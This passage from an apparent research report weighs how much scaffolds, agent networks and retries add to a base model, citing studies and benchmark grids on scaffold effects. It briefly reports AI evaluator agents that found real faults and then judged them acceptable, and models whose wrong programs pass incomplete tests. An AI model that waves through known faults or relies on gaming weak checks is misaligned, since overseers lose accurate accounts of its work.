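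The more original part of the hypothesis is about the connections between agents. An agent can use another agent's skills only if it can find that agent, tell it what to do and understand its answer. Shared protocols make this easier. The Model Context Protocol gives models a standard way to reach tools and data, and Agent2Agent gives agents a standard way to communicate. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents.

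Suppose an agent can do a job for $1.00 and a specialist can do it equally well for 60 cents. If it costs 50 cents to find the specialist, explain the job and check the result, the agent should do the work itself. If a shared protocol cuts that cost to 10 cents, passing the job on saves 30 cents. As these transaction costs fall, more jobs are worth passing on and the network becomes denser. Tomašev and colleagues expect the network's collective intelligence to depend on its density, but they don't measure how much ability each extra connection adds.

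They also warn that adoption could be slow. When businesses adopted electricity and computers, they first had to spend money on reorganising, and measured productivity fell before it improved. The network of agents will stay sparse if connecting them remains expensive, but it could grow very quickly if connecting them becomes almost free. The network's ability could also jump when somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the program that divides up tasks and chooses which agent does each part.

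Neither curve in Cotra's forecast includes any of this. Developers might already have trained every model that a patchwork needs, and the date of transformative AI would then depend on how long it took to connect them. It could arrive after the curves cross if businesses reorganise slowly, or before they cross if a network of weaker models is enough. A forecaster would need to know how transaction costs are changing, but there is no long historical series for them as there is for the price of computation.

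It might also be hard to tell when patchwork AGI had arrived, because the network has no single owner who could test it on a fixed set of tasks, as a developer can test a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can complete, how often new combinations produce new abilities, and whether stable clusters of agents form. They would count a network that hires people for narrow or physical jobs as patchwork AGI in a weaker sense, provided the AI agents set the objectives and coordinate the work. Like Cotra's venture capital example, this drops the requirement that AI do everything alone.

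### The case for specialising, and for variety

Some researchers argue that developers should build specialised systems, whether or not they are likely to. In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) begin with objections to specialising. One is that narrow, repetitive work bores and harms workers, which they don't think applies to algorithms. Another is that a company may do better to own its whole supply chain when contracts with suppliers are hard to write. El-Mhamdi and colleagues accept this, but point out that large integrated companies gain power over their customers and that a security failure at one such company can affect everyone who depends on it.

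The hardest objection for them is statistical. Models often do better when they learn from all kinds of data, and a result called Stein's paradox gives one reason why combining data can help even when the subjects are unrelated. Suppose someone measures three unrelated quantities, each with a typical random error of 1, and gets 1, 2 and 2. The obvious estimates are the measurements themselves. The James–Stein method instead multiplies all n measurements by the same factor:

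**1 − (n − 2) / (sum of the squared measurements)**

Here the factor is 1 − 1/9, so the estimates become about 0.89, 1.78 and 1.78. With three or more quantities and normally distributed errors, this method has a lower expected total squared error than the obvious one, whatever the true values are.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the result ignores the cost of computation, and that pooling data makes it easier for someone to expose private information or corrupt what the model learns. The guarantee is also limited to the total error. The estimate of a single quantity can get worse, so someone who cares only about that quantity may still prefer to estimate it separately. The paradox is a reason to expect general training to help on average, but it doesn't prove that a general model will beat every specialist at its own task.

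Their definition of specialisation also makes the argument less useful for forecasting. They call a system specialised if outside users can ask it to do only a few things, and they note that such a system may have trillions of parameters. Under this definition, a company that trained an enormous general model and sold it only as a translator would be selling a specialised system. The definition makes sense for security or auditing, but a system can meet it regardless of how large its training run was.

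In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, the philosophers Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) focus more on varied systems than on narrow ones. They argue that scientific breakthroughs usually come from groups whose members think differently. Such groups try more ideas, are slower to settle on a wrong answer, and can include both cautious members who check the evidence and others who speculate. For example, most researchers believed for decades that excess acid caused stomach ulcers, and an influential 1954 study seemed to rule out bacteria. A few people kept working on the bacterial explanation, which turned out to be right.

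They also rely on a theorem by Lu Hong and Scott Page, which gives conditions under which a varied group can be expected to solve a hard problem better than a group of the best individuals. A toy version shows why. A searcher moves along a row of boxes containing different prizes, comparing the prize in front of him only with those two and five boxes ahead. If neither is better, he stops. A copy of him would stop at the same box, but a searcher who looks three boxes ahead may find a better prize, and the first may be able to carry on from there.

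Copies of a language model can give different answers, because their output is partly random and people can prompt them differently. They may still share many blind spots, and so may models from different companies if the training data and methods are similar. The argument from variety therefore favours separately trained models, but only if their training makes them get stuck in different places. It also doesn't imply that each model can be trained with little compute. The people who worked out the structure of DNA had different skills, but each was a capable scientist. A varied team of equally capable AI models might require several enormous training runs instead of one.

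Singer and Garzino Demo blame the neglect of such teams on how the industry measures success. Developers have found that models improve predictably with scale, benchmarks mostly rank individual models, and a company whose model comes top gets publicity, customers and investment. Researchers therefore aim to build a single, maximally powerful model, and even forecasters ask when "the" first AGI will arrive. If they are right, the single-model assumption has some support as a prediction of what companies will pay for. A varied team of models might need less computation in total, but it can't bring transformative AI sooner unless somebody builds it.

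## The view that the base model sets the limit

Noam Brown, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, thinks a model needs a certain level of ability before extra effort helps. In Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, he said that a pigeon asked to think hard about chess won't get better at the game even if it thinks for a thousand years. For the same reason, he believed that teaching GPT-2 to reason at length would have achieved almost nothing. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models* (2026), he added that GPT-3 could do little more with a budget of $10 million than with $10.

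Brown also argues more broadly that scaffolds, which many developers call harnesses, are a crutch. He thinks "the ideal harness is no harness" and expects scale to make many of them unnecessary. People who build agents say similar things. *Scaffolding is tech debt against the next model* quotes Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, as saying that his team constantly has to choose between doing engineering work that extends a model's ability by perhaps 10 to 20% and waiting for the next model. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026), by Lance Martin, warns that every scaffold contains assumptions about what the model can't do, and that these go out of date as models improve.

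### A weak claim and a strong one

The weak claim is that no scaffold can make up for a model below some minimum capability. The strong claim is that a scaffold adds little to what its model could do alone, or adds nothing that lasts. Brown's pigeon example supports the weak claim, and his description of scaffolds as a crutch is a version of the strong one.

The weak claim is hard to deny, but it is of little use to a forecaster without an estimate of how capable the minimum model has to be. Suppose a transformative model would take 1e34 FLOP to train. If the weakest model that could do the same job in a good scaffold takes 5e33, Cotra's calculation barely changes. If it takes 1e31, the requirement drops by three orders of magnitude. The weak claim is true in both cases, but the strong claim is true only in the first.

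The experimental evidence on the strong claim is mixed. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that the choice of scaffold mattered less for newer Claude models than for an older one. Starace (2026) predicted in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* that better models would depend less on their scaffolds, but found no such general pattern. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did. Starace's results don't count against the weak claim, because every model in that comparison was far more capable than GPT-3.

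In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave successive models the same simple scaffold and found that newer models usually achieved more with a large budget. This fits the weak claim well. It also suggests that a better model can make a scaffold more valuable, which the strong claim leaves out.

### Steps that no retry can fix

A checker with retries can rescue a model that sometimes gets a step right. Suppose, though, that 0.5% of steps are beyond the model, so it fails them every time. Even with a perfect checker and unlimited retries, which eliminate every other error, it completes a 100-step task with probability:

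**0.995^100 ≈ 61%**

The model would complete 0.7% of 1,000-step tasks. A model with a tenth as many impossible steps would complete 95% of 100-step tasks and 61% of 1,000-step tasks. More retries wouldn't change these numbers.

The calculation assumes that impossible steps are scattered at random. If they were instead clustered ten to a task, they would all fall in 5% of the 100-step tasks, and the system could complete the other 95%. Its average success rate would be much higher, but the tasks it couldn't complete would matter a lot if they included the hardest parts of scientific research.

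Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found something similar in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which the player swaps two blocks of pieces by sliding and jumping them. They gave OpenAI's o4-mini the winning strategy and asked for each move in a separate call. The model almost always got most moves right, but on the larger puzzles it got a few of them wrong more than half the time. MAKER's voting method makes errors on those moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake, the right answer wins 23% of votes that require a three-vote lead, and only 2% of those that require a ten-vote lead. With 13 pieces in each block, which takes 195 moves, voting never solved the puzzle.

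The benefit of retries also depends on the checker. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, point out that a model can keep trying until it produces a wrong answer that passes. Suppose a weak model writes a correct program 20% of the time, and the tests pass every correct program and a tenth of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, 20 correct programs and eight wrong ones pass, so a program that passes is correct 71% of the time. Allowing more attempts doesn't improve those odds. A stronger model that is right 75% of the time does better with a single attempt. On two programming benchmarks with incomplete tests, Stroebl and colleagues also found that wrong programs passed more often when they came from weaker models.

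The best reply is that some checkers hardly ever make mistakes, such as proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof. With a perfect checker, a system only has to find the right answer once. Brown's example is sudoku, which any model could eventually solve by guessing numbers and checking whether they fit. But a puzzle with 50 empty squares has about 5e47 possible fillings, so the model still has to make the right answer likely enough for the system to find it with the compute available. A step that works once in a thousand attempts is very unlikely to succeed within ten attempts but almost certain to succeed within 10,000.

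An apparent limit of the model can also be a limit of the scaffold. *ReCreate* (2026) compares five coding agents that all used GPT-4o on the same 300 software problems. The best agent solved 147, but the five together solved 184, so the other 37 were evidently within the model's reach. Some of this gain may be luck, since five agents get five attempts, and benefiting from it would still require recognising the right answer. Pushkin and Abbé offer cleaner evidence. They had o4-mini work out the next eight moves instead of one when voters disagreed about a move, and it then solved the 13-piece puzzle 76% of the time. They also found that different models struggled with different moves, so a second model might help with steps that the first always gets wrong.

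### Work that doesn't divide

The voting that Meyerson and colleagues used works only on steps that the model usually gets right, and some work may be impossible to divide into such steps. If a proof depends on one unexpected idea, a scaffold can separate finding the idea from checking the details, but finding the idea may be nearly as hard as the whole problem.

Brown ran into this with poker programs, which he had studied for his doctorate. Recent models made his old algorithms run far faster, but they couldn't produce a new algorithm that beat every published one, even with a lot of time. A model can speed up a program piece by piece and time each change, but nobody has a similar list of small steps that leads to a new algorithm. Brown thought a scaffold that constrained the search might eventually find one, and he expected models to get better at this kind of work.

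Dividing a task too finely can also make it harder. A call given only the current position in Checkers Jumping can't detect that an earlier move was a mistake, or that the next one leads to a dead end. This is partly why looking eight moves ahead helped.

A task that seems indivisible may be divisible in a way nobody has found yet. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerned how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. People then found that they could get the disproof from GPT-5.5, which was already public, by asking it to list possible approaches and then telling it to pursue a promising one. Brown thinks a general-purpose scaffold could have tried every approach on the list for between $1,000 and $100,000.

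This is good evidence against the strong claim, because the older model had an ability that nobody had managed to use. But it is less decisive than it sounds, since the people steering GPT-5.5 already knew that the conjecture was false, which makes a promising approach much easier to recognise. The model also had to be good enough to list the right approach and carry it out.

### The manager is a model too

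The program that runs a scaffold can be very simple, since the model usually plans the work, decides what to delegate and judges the results. A model too weak to do the work may also be too weak to manage it. If it divides a job badly, the other agents can do their parts perfectly and still produce the wrong thing.

Rajasekaran (2026) reports in *Harness design for long-running application development* that early scaffolds at Anthropic greatly improved Claude's web design and coding until both reached ceilings. According to *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks*, a commentary on that work, the first evaluator agents found real faults in the results and then decided the faults were acceptable. More rounds of review by such an agent wouldn't help much.

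Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, looked at delegation more directly. They used a scaffold called a recursive language model, in which the model writes code to break up a problem and can call other models to solve the parts. The test problems combined smaller ones that models could solve separately. The scaffold raised GPT-5.2's overall score from 38.7% to 50.6%, but its mathematics score fell from 26% to under 6%. The model often tried brute-force calculations that crashed the program, and when it delegated, it rarely checked the answers.

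Claude Code then read the records of these failures and wrote advice that raised the overall score to 65.6%. *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis* (Zhang, Li and Khattab, 2026) argues that models are already good enough for the next leap in capabilities, and the result supports this view, since nobody retrained GPT-5.2. But the advice came from another capable model that had seen what went wrong on the same kind of problem, not from GPT-5.2 itself.

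The model that manages a system doesn't always have to be as capable as the best model in it. Brown thinks a weak model can sometimes recognise that a problem is too hard and pass it to a stronger one, although it may be overconfident. Alternatively, a strong model can design the scaffold in advance. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini with scaffolds built this way outperformed the larger GPT-5.4 without one. That could make a system much cheaper to run, but somebody still has to train the strong model first.

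People can also manage the work. Brown used GPT-5.2 to write a program for the final stage of a poker hand and finished about five times faster than he would have alone. He compared it to working with a graduate student, because he knew where the model would go wrong and could suggest fixes. Human management lowers the ability the model needs, and it already makes models useful for work they can't manage themselves. It would help less with Cotra's automated scientist, which would have to work too fast for a human to read each result and decide what to do next.

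### Gains that move into the next training run

Even when a scaffold clearly helps, developers may soon train the same behaviour into the model. The gain then comes from the next training run, and the scaffold is no longer needed.

Step-by-step reasoning is the clearest case. *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training* traces how people first prompted models to do it, then used scaffolds to organise longer attempts, and finally trained models to control more of the process. Brown recalls that engineers put a lot of work into systems that called GPT-4o many times to make it reason. Once reasoning models arrived, developers could just ask them the question, and in many ways the scaffolding made the results worse.

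Tool use seems to have gone the same way. Toolformer's developers had to teach a model to call a calculator, whereas recent models may learn to use tools inside a complete product. *better models worse tools* suggests that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very similar. The evidence is a possible side effect of that training. In one user's session, Opus 4.8 failed around 20% of the time, and the failures stopped when the software strictly enforced the format of tool calls. The training explanation is a hypothesis, but if it's right, the model has learned the conventions of one particular scaffold, which doesn't mean it no longer needs one.

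Models have also taken over some of the orchestration. Anthropic found that Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish long tasks early as it approached the limit on how much text it could take in, so engineers programmed the scaffold to clear that text periodically. Opus 4.5 didn't have the problem, so the resets became "dead weight". *Harness Design Moves, Not Shrinks* reports that with Opus 4.6, Rajasekaran's scaffold no longer had to divide the work into short sprints, because the model stayed on track for more than two hours. The AI Corner's *Anthropic Deleted 80% of Claude Code's Prompt. It Got Smarter* reports that Cherny's team gave Opus 5 a one-line instruction to rewrite 100,000 lines of code in another programming language, and thousands of parallel agents finished the job in 11 days. Nobody had to write a plan for the agents, but running them still required software.

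Not every gain of this kind makes the scaffold obsolete. Many agents use compaction, in which the model summarises its earlier work to make room for more. With the same compaction setup, Anthropic's score on a web research benchmark rose from 43% with Sonnet 4.5 to 84% with Opus 4.6, presumably because the newer model was much better at deciding what to remember. Procedures written by developers still helped GPT-5.6 Sol in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026).

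There may be a limit to how much a model can absorb without getting larger. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026), in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, put a small language model in a scaffold that combined many attempts at each competition mathematics problem. With the scaffold, the model solved 43.6% of the problems, using 85 calls per problem. They then trained the same model on records of the scaffold's work so that it could solve each problem in one response. Its accuracy levelled off near 36%. A model with a little over twice as many parameters, trained in the same way, scored higher than the small model had with the scaffold.

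They also prove a theoretical version of this result, which can be illustrated with a map of one-way streets. Checking whether a street leads directly from one junction to another takes one look-up. A scaffold can find out whether any route connects two distant junctions by keeping a list of the junctions it has reached and looking up where each one leads. For 1,000 junctions, this takes at most a million look-ups.

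Gai and colleagues show that a network with a fixed number of layers can't answer every such question in one pass, however it is trained. The proof assumes that the network doesn't grow too fast as maps get larger, and that a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory, NL ⊄ TC⁰, is true. The result still holds if the network can write out a chain of reasoning whose length grows only with the logarithm of the map's size. It doesn't cover longer chains, and in a separate experiment on arithmetic, longer reasoning closed the gap. A developer can therefore absorb the scaffold's gain into the model by training a larger one or letting it reason for longer. Developers have been doing both, so the result is a better argument against absorption within one generation of models than across several.

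When developers train a scaffolding technique into a model, the model can do more with the same training computation. Forecasters already count that improvement as algorithmic progress, so adding the old scaffold's benefit separately would count it twice.

But a temporary advantage can change a forecast. Suppose a system reaches the transformative threshold in 2031 with the help of a scaffold, and a model reaches it without the scaffold in 2032. Transformative AI then arrives in 2031, even though the scaffold is obsolete within a year. If developers keep inventing scaffolds that give each new model a similar advantage, systems can stay a year ahead of models alone indefinitely, even though each scaffold is soon obsolete.

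The lead may be much shorter than a year. Brown says OpenAI releases a new model every two or three months, and guesses that each one makes a result like the Erdős disproof 10 to 100 times cheaper. At that rate, a scaffold that uses 100 times as much computation to find an answer might be only one or two releases ahead of a model that can find it without the extra computation.

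## How much agents gain from a better model and from better scaffolding

To measure how much an agent's model and scaffold each contribute to its score, researchers have to vary the two separately. The cleanest way is to run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which is expensive and was rare until recently. When Sayash Kapoor and colleagues built the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), they found only two benchmarks on which anyone had tested at least four of their listed models in the same scaffold. They then spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts across nine models and nine benchmarks.

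Researchers can divide the variation in agents' scores between the model and the scaffold, as in this invented example. Model A scores 60 in one scaffold and 50 in another, while model B scores 40 and 30 in the same two scaffolds. The models' averages, 55 and 35, are each 10 points from the overall average of 45. The scaffolds' averages, 50 and 40, are each 5 points from it. Squaring these distances gives 100 and 25, so the model accounts for 80% of the variation and the scaffold for 20%.

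If B's two scores are swapped, so that it gets 30 in the first scaffold and 40 in the second, the model still accounts for 80%, but the scaffolds are equally good on average. The other 20% is an interaction, meaning that which scaffold is better depends on the model.

### Three grids of scores

In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five models with 26 to 120 billion parameters in five scaffolds, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Their 107 medical tasks included calculating risk scores, finding a fact in a patient's long history and resolving a refused insurance claim across several websites. They ran everything three times, which let them separate luck from the effects of the model and the scaffold.

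*Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used stronger models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. It tested five models in four scaffolds on three benchmarks: TUA-Bench (general work on a command line), ALE-CLI (professional tasks) and Terminal-Bench 4 (hard technical tasks). *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 tasks, such as cleaning sales data and preparing reports.

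Wang and colleagues calculated the shares in the first row below. The shares in the other rows come from applying the same method to the published scores. The two groups behind those scores evaluated only one run of each combination, so the interaction shares in those rows also include random variation between runs.

| Study | Grid | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
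| Wang and colleagues | 5 models, 5 scaffolds | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Li and colleagues, Terminal-Bench 4 | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 88% | 2% | 10% | Not separated |
| Li and colleagues, TUA-Bench | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 33% | 30% | 37% | Not separated |
| Li and colleagues, ALE-CLI | 5 models, 4 scaffolds | 33% | 36% | 31% | Not separated |
| Yao and colleagues | 10 models, 7 scaffolds | 51% | 11% | 38% | Not separated |

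The model usually matters more, but these percentages depend heavily on which models the researchers chose. On Terminal-Bench 4, the five models' averages ranged from 7% to 54%. If Li and colleagues had left out the two weakest, the model's share would have been 48% instead of 88%. In the Harness-Bench grid, one small model, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65 in one scaffold and 26 in another. Leaving that model out raises the model's share from 51% to 71%. A forecaster therefore can't take a model share of 58% from one study and apply it elsewhere.

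Each model's range of scores is easier to interpret. This table gives the lowest and highest scores that Li and colleagues recorded for each model across all scaffolds, including Claude Code for Opus 5 and Codex for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | TUA-Bench | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58–69% | 30–57% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 61–66% | 49–60% |
| GLM-5.3 | 54–63% | 32–43% |
| Kimi K3 | 51–64% | 11–29% |
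| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52–63% | 3–10% |

On TUA-Bench, the models' score ranges overlap so much that the choice of scaffold could put almost any of them ahead of any other. On Terminal-Bench 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro did not come close to GPT-6 Astra with any scaffold, and Kimi K3's best score was slightly below Opus 5's worst. Terminal-Bench 4 is harder and therefore more relevant here, since a transformative system would have to do work that weaker models mostly fail at.

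### Contrary evidence from the leaderboard

Scaffolds look more important in analyses of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, studied a later version with 29,923 attempts, 13 scaffolds and 54 models (counting each reasoning-effort setting as a separate model). They found about even odds that scaffolds varied more than models in general strength, and an 84% probability that scaffolds varied more in which tasks they helped with.

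They then estimated how closely the order of the same models would match under two different scaffolds, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on one about reproducing scientific results. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of a model ranking by at most about 0.10, because the leaderboard has only two or three scaffolds for each benchmark.

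Gundlach and colleagues used the same leaderboard and found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in price-performance than models did. The leaderboard typically compares a general-purpose scaffold with one written for the particular benchmark. In the most extreme cases, switching between the two made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that better algorithms make a fixed level of performance about ten times cheaper each year, so a 100-fold saving equals about two years of algorithmic progress.

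That is a large saving, but it isn't what a training forecast estimates. The regression compares agents' scores at equal cost, so a scaffold can do very well by wasting fewer tokens, without letting the model do anything new. Many of the leaderboard's scaffolds also appear on only one benchmark, so their designs may not work well on others.

### How much changes when nothing changes

An agent run twice on the same tasks rarely passes exactly the same ones. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4o's score on 15 customer-service tasks fell from 67% to 40%, a difference of only four tasks, when the researchers changed its scaffold. When they reran a different agent with nothing changed, its score rose from 73% to 87%, a difference of two tasks.

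In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) used reruns as their baseline for comparison. They tested seven models and three coding scaffolds: Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. The main tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that an agent solves by changing a program so that it passes hidden tests.

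On the 45 hardest tasks, rerunning the same agent changed 13% of the outcomes, from pass to fail or the reverse. Changing the scaffold also changed 13%, and changing the model changed 26%. These are medians over many pairs of runs, and they suggest that swapping one of these scaffolds for another usually changed no more outcomes than rerunning the same agent.

On the other 445 tasks that Liu and Han could score, the average scores of Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent across four models differed by 0.2 points, and the data rule out an average difference of more than about two points. The scores were this close even though Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800.

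There were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points lower than the other two scaffolds on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, it scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent on the hard tasks in both runs. A developer could not have used either result to choose a scaffold for another model.

Liu and Han also calculated that a study with 45 tasks would detect a true difference of 13 points only about half the time, while one with 445 tasks would detect a difference of 5 points about four times in five. Many published gains from scaffolds are smaller than 13 points, and some are smaller than 5. Nearly all such comparisons rest on a single run of each combination.

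*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) supports their conclusion that scaffolds mostly change the number of tokens used. It compared scaffolds on two models and found differences of at most 8 points in the pass rate but a 40-fold difference in token cost. But all the scaffolds in these comparisons let the model read files, run commands and see the results. The comparisons therefore show how much an elaborate scaffold adds to a simple one, not how a model would do without a scaffold.

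### How scaffolds lose points

Records of individual attempts explain many of the larger differences, and the causes are often mundane. Li and colleagues found that one scaffold, PI, had no default time limit for commands, so 34 attempts got stuck waiting for a command that never finished. Another, OpenHands, stops a run when the model repeats a failing action. This ended 55 runs, 48 of them because Kimi K3 kept sending an edit request with the content missing. A third, openJiuwen, resumed 100 runs after a response hit its length limit, and 48 of those later scored some points.

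OpenCode's deficit with Qwen3.8-27B probably has a similar cause. OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue a response that has been cut off. 34 attempts ended with a cut-off response, and 33 of them failed.

Wang and colleagues separated failing to answer from answering wrongly. On two of their four kinds of task, the share of attempts that ended with any answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between scaffolds. On questions that the model answered under every scaffold, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. Much of what looks like extra ability in the better scaffold therefore comes from the model giving an answer more often.

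Although two working scaffolds often perform about equally well, some parts of a scaffold can be essential for long tasks. Wang and colleagues built a simple scaffold whose parts they could switch off one at a time. Without the part that summarised older text, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of room in its context window in 67 of 72 browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to 5%. Removing the planning tool didn't change that model's success rate, but reduced GPT-OSS-120B's from 18% to almost zero.

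### METR's comparison on longer tasks

METR's measure of progress, the time horizon, is useful here because it covers tasks that take from seconds to many hours. METR times human experts on each task, then fits a curve for how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. METR publishes updated results in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, and version 1.1 uses a larger set of tasks than the original.

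A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about five hours, and the agent usually finishes them much faster. The estimates are imprecise. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

METR normally uses two scaffolds of its own. ReAct is a plain loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. In Triframe, the model generates advice for itself, then proposes several actions and rates them, and the scaffold carries out the highest-rated one. Sceptics suspected that commercial coding agents would do much better because of the work companies had put into them.

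In February 2026, METR (2026) compared scaffolds on two models. Opus 4.5 did about as well in Claude Code as in ReAct. When METR repeated the calculation on random resamples of the tasks, Claude Code came out ahead in 50.7% of them. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5% of resamples. Neither difference was statistically significant.

METR raised Claude Code's token budget from 8 million to 32 million in case it needed more, but the estimated horizon barely changed. METR also noticed behaviour that suited a product better than a test, such as GPT-5 in Codex offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in as the agent works, but nobody does this in METR's tasks.

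The error bars are so wide that this comparison could easily miss a gain of 20 or 30%, but it is better evidence against a very large one. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and early 2025, and faster after that, so a scaffold would have to double a model's horizon to match around half a year of progress. METR found no sign that either product did this.

### Whether better models need less help

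If scaffolds mostly make up for models' weaknesses, they should help less as models improve. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by comparing mini-SWE-agent with the more elaborate OpenCode on ten Qwen and DeepSeek models.

On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software repairs, OpenCode's advantage over mini-SWE-agent fell from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. But with the DeepSeek models, OpenCode hardly helped the weakest, helped the middle ones more, and scored almost the same as mini-SWE-agent with the strongest, at 34.3% against 33.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that a model must be good enough to use a complex scaffold, but that a very good one can manage without it.

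The decline is clearer in the public SWE-bench Verified results they also collected. OpenHands beat mini-SWE-agent by 13.6 points with Claude 3.7 Sonnet but by only 5.5 with its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet.

They got the opposite result on ProgramBench, where an agent has to write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. On a sample of these tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in the elaborate scaffold. On the full set, Qwen3.7-Max scored 42.9 in mini-SWE-agent, 51.7 in OpenCode and 52.3 in Claude Code. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained almost as much. The elaborate scaffold seems to have organised work that weaker models couldn't do in either scaffold.

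The ProgramBench result is probably the more reliable of the two. The decline with the Qwen models is about 3 points on 300 tasks, within the range Liu and Han would expect from chance. The gains on ProgramBench are two or three times as large and appear with two models and two elaborate scaffolds.

Starace also found that scaffolding produced a large gain for a strong model on GAIA, a test of general research questions. Claude Opus 4.7 answered 56% of the harder questions in a plain loop and 84% in a scaffold that had it plan, act and review its progress. These figures exclude attempts affected by a software fault. On the easier questions, the gap between its best and worst scaffolds was only 3 points.

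The 28 points are hard to attribute to planning and review alone, for two reasons. The plain loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor, so the tools differed as well as the structure. Starace also turned off the models' reasoning mode to save money, and a scaffold that makes a model plan should help more when the model can't first reason at length by itself.

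Yao and colleagues compared many more combinations and found that models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds. This held even without Qwen3.8-27B, the most erratic model. But these averages include partial credit. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest average and varied little, yet the share of tasks it completed perfectly differed by 9 percentage points between scaffolds. When an agent works unsupervised, failing at one part of a task may matter as much as getting the rest right.

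### When a weaker model comes out ahead

In each of these grids, some weaker models in good scaffolds beat stronger models in bad ones. On Terminal-Bench 4, GLM-5.3 scored 43% in its best scaffold, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in its worst. In the Harness-Bench grid, Qwen3.8-27B scored 65.1 in OpenCode, while GPT-5.6 Terra scored 64.2 in Nanobot.

Scores for the same model in different scaffolds suggest that such reversals should be common. According to *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* reports that GPT-5's results on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard ranged from 33.9% to 49.6%. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Elsewhere,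 Epoch AI concludes that the scaffold affects scores on this benchmark as much as the model's raw ability does.

These differences are larger than the gaps between many neighbouring models, which is a good reason to distrust rankings that mix scaffolds. They are a weaker reason to think that scaffolding can replace a better model, because the developer of the stronger model can use a good scaffold too. GPT-5.6 Terra scored 67.1 in OpenCode, ahead of the smaller model, and Opus 5 reached 57% in its best scaffold, well ahead of GLM-5.3.

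A harder test compares the models when each uses its best scaffold. On ALE-CLI, Kimi K3's top score was 54.9 and Claude Opus 5's was 54.3. The difference is tiny, and the 99 tasks were run once, but a good scaffold brought Kimi K3 level with Opus 5, which had led by 14 points when both models used OpenHands. Better scaffolding can therefore close a real gap between two recent models on some professional work, although Opus 5 did much better on Terminal-Bench 4.

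That is different from closing the gap between a recent model and a transformative one. Nobody can test a transformative model yet, so researchers have to extrapolate from differences among existing models. The Terminal-Bench 4 results suggest caution, because the gap that scaffolding could close was much smaller than the gap between the best and worst models.

### Predicting an agent's score from its model

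If the model matters most, its general ability should predict how well an agent built on it will do. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) tested this in *Observational Scaling Laws*. They collected the scores of dozens of public models on ordinary benchmarks, such as tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. Models that did well on one tended to do well on the others, so a few numbers could summarise each model's abilities. The simplest version of their prediction uses a single number, S:

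**Agent score = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × S))**

The constants a and b depend on the agent test. The formula gives an S-shaped curve, so the same improvement in the model has a large effect on scores in the middle and a small one near 0% or 100%. Raising a + b × S from −1 to 0 takes the score from 27% to 50%, but raising it from 3 to 4 takes it only from 95% to 98%. Ruan and colleagues fitted such curves to weaker models and used them to predict GPT-4's results on agent tasks quite accurately.

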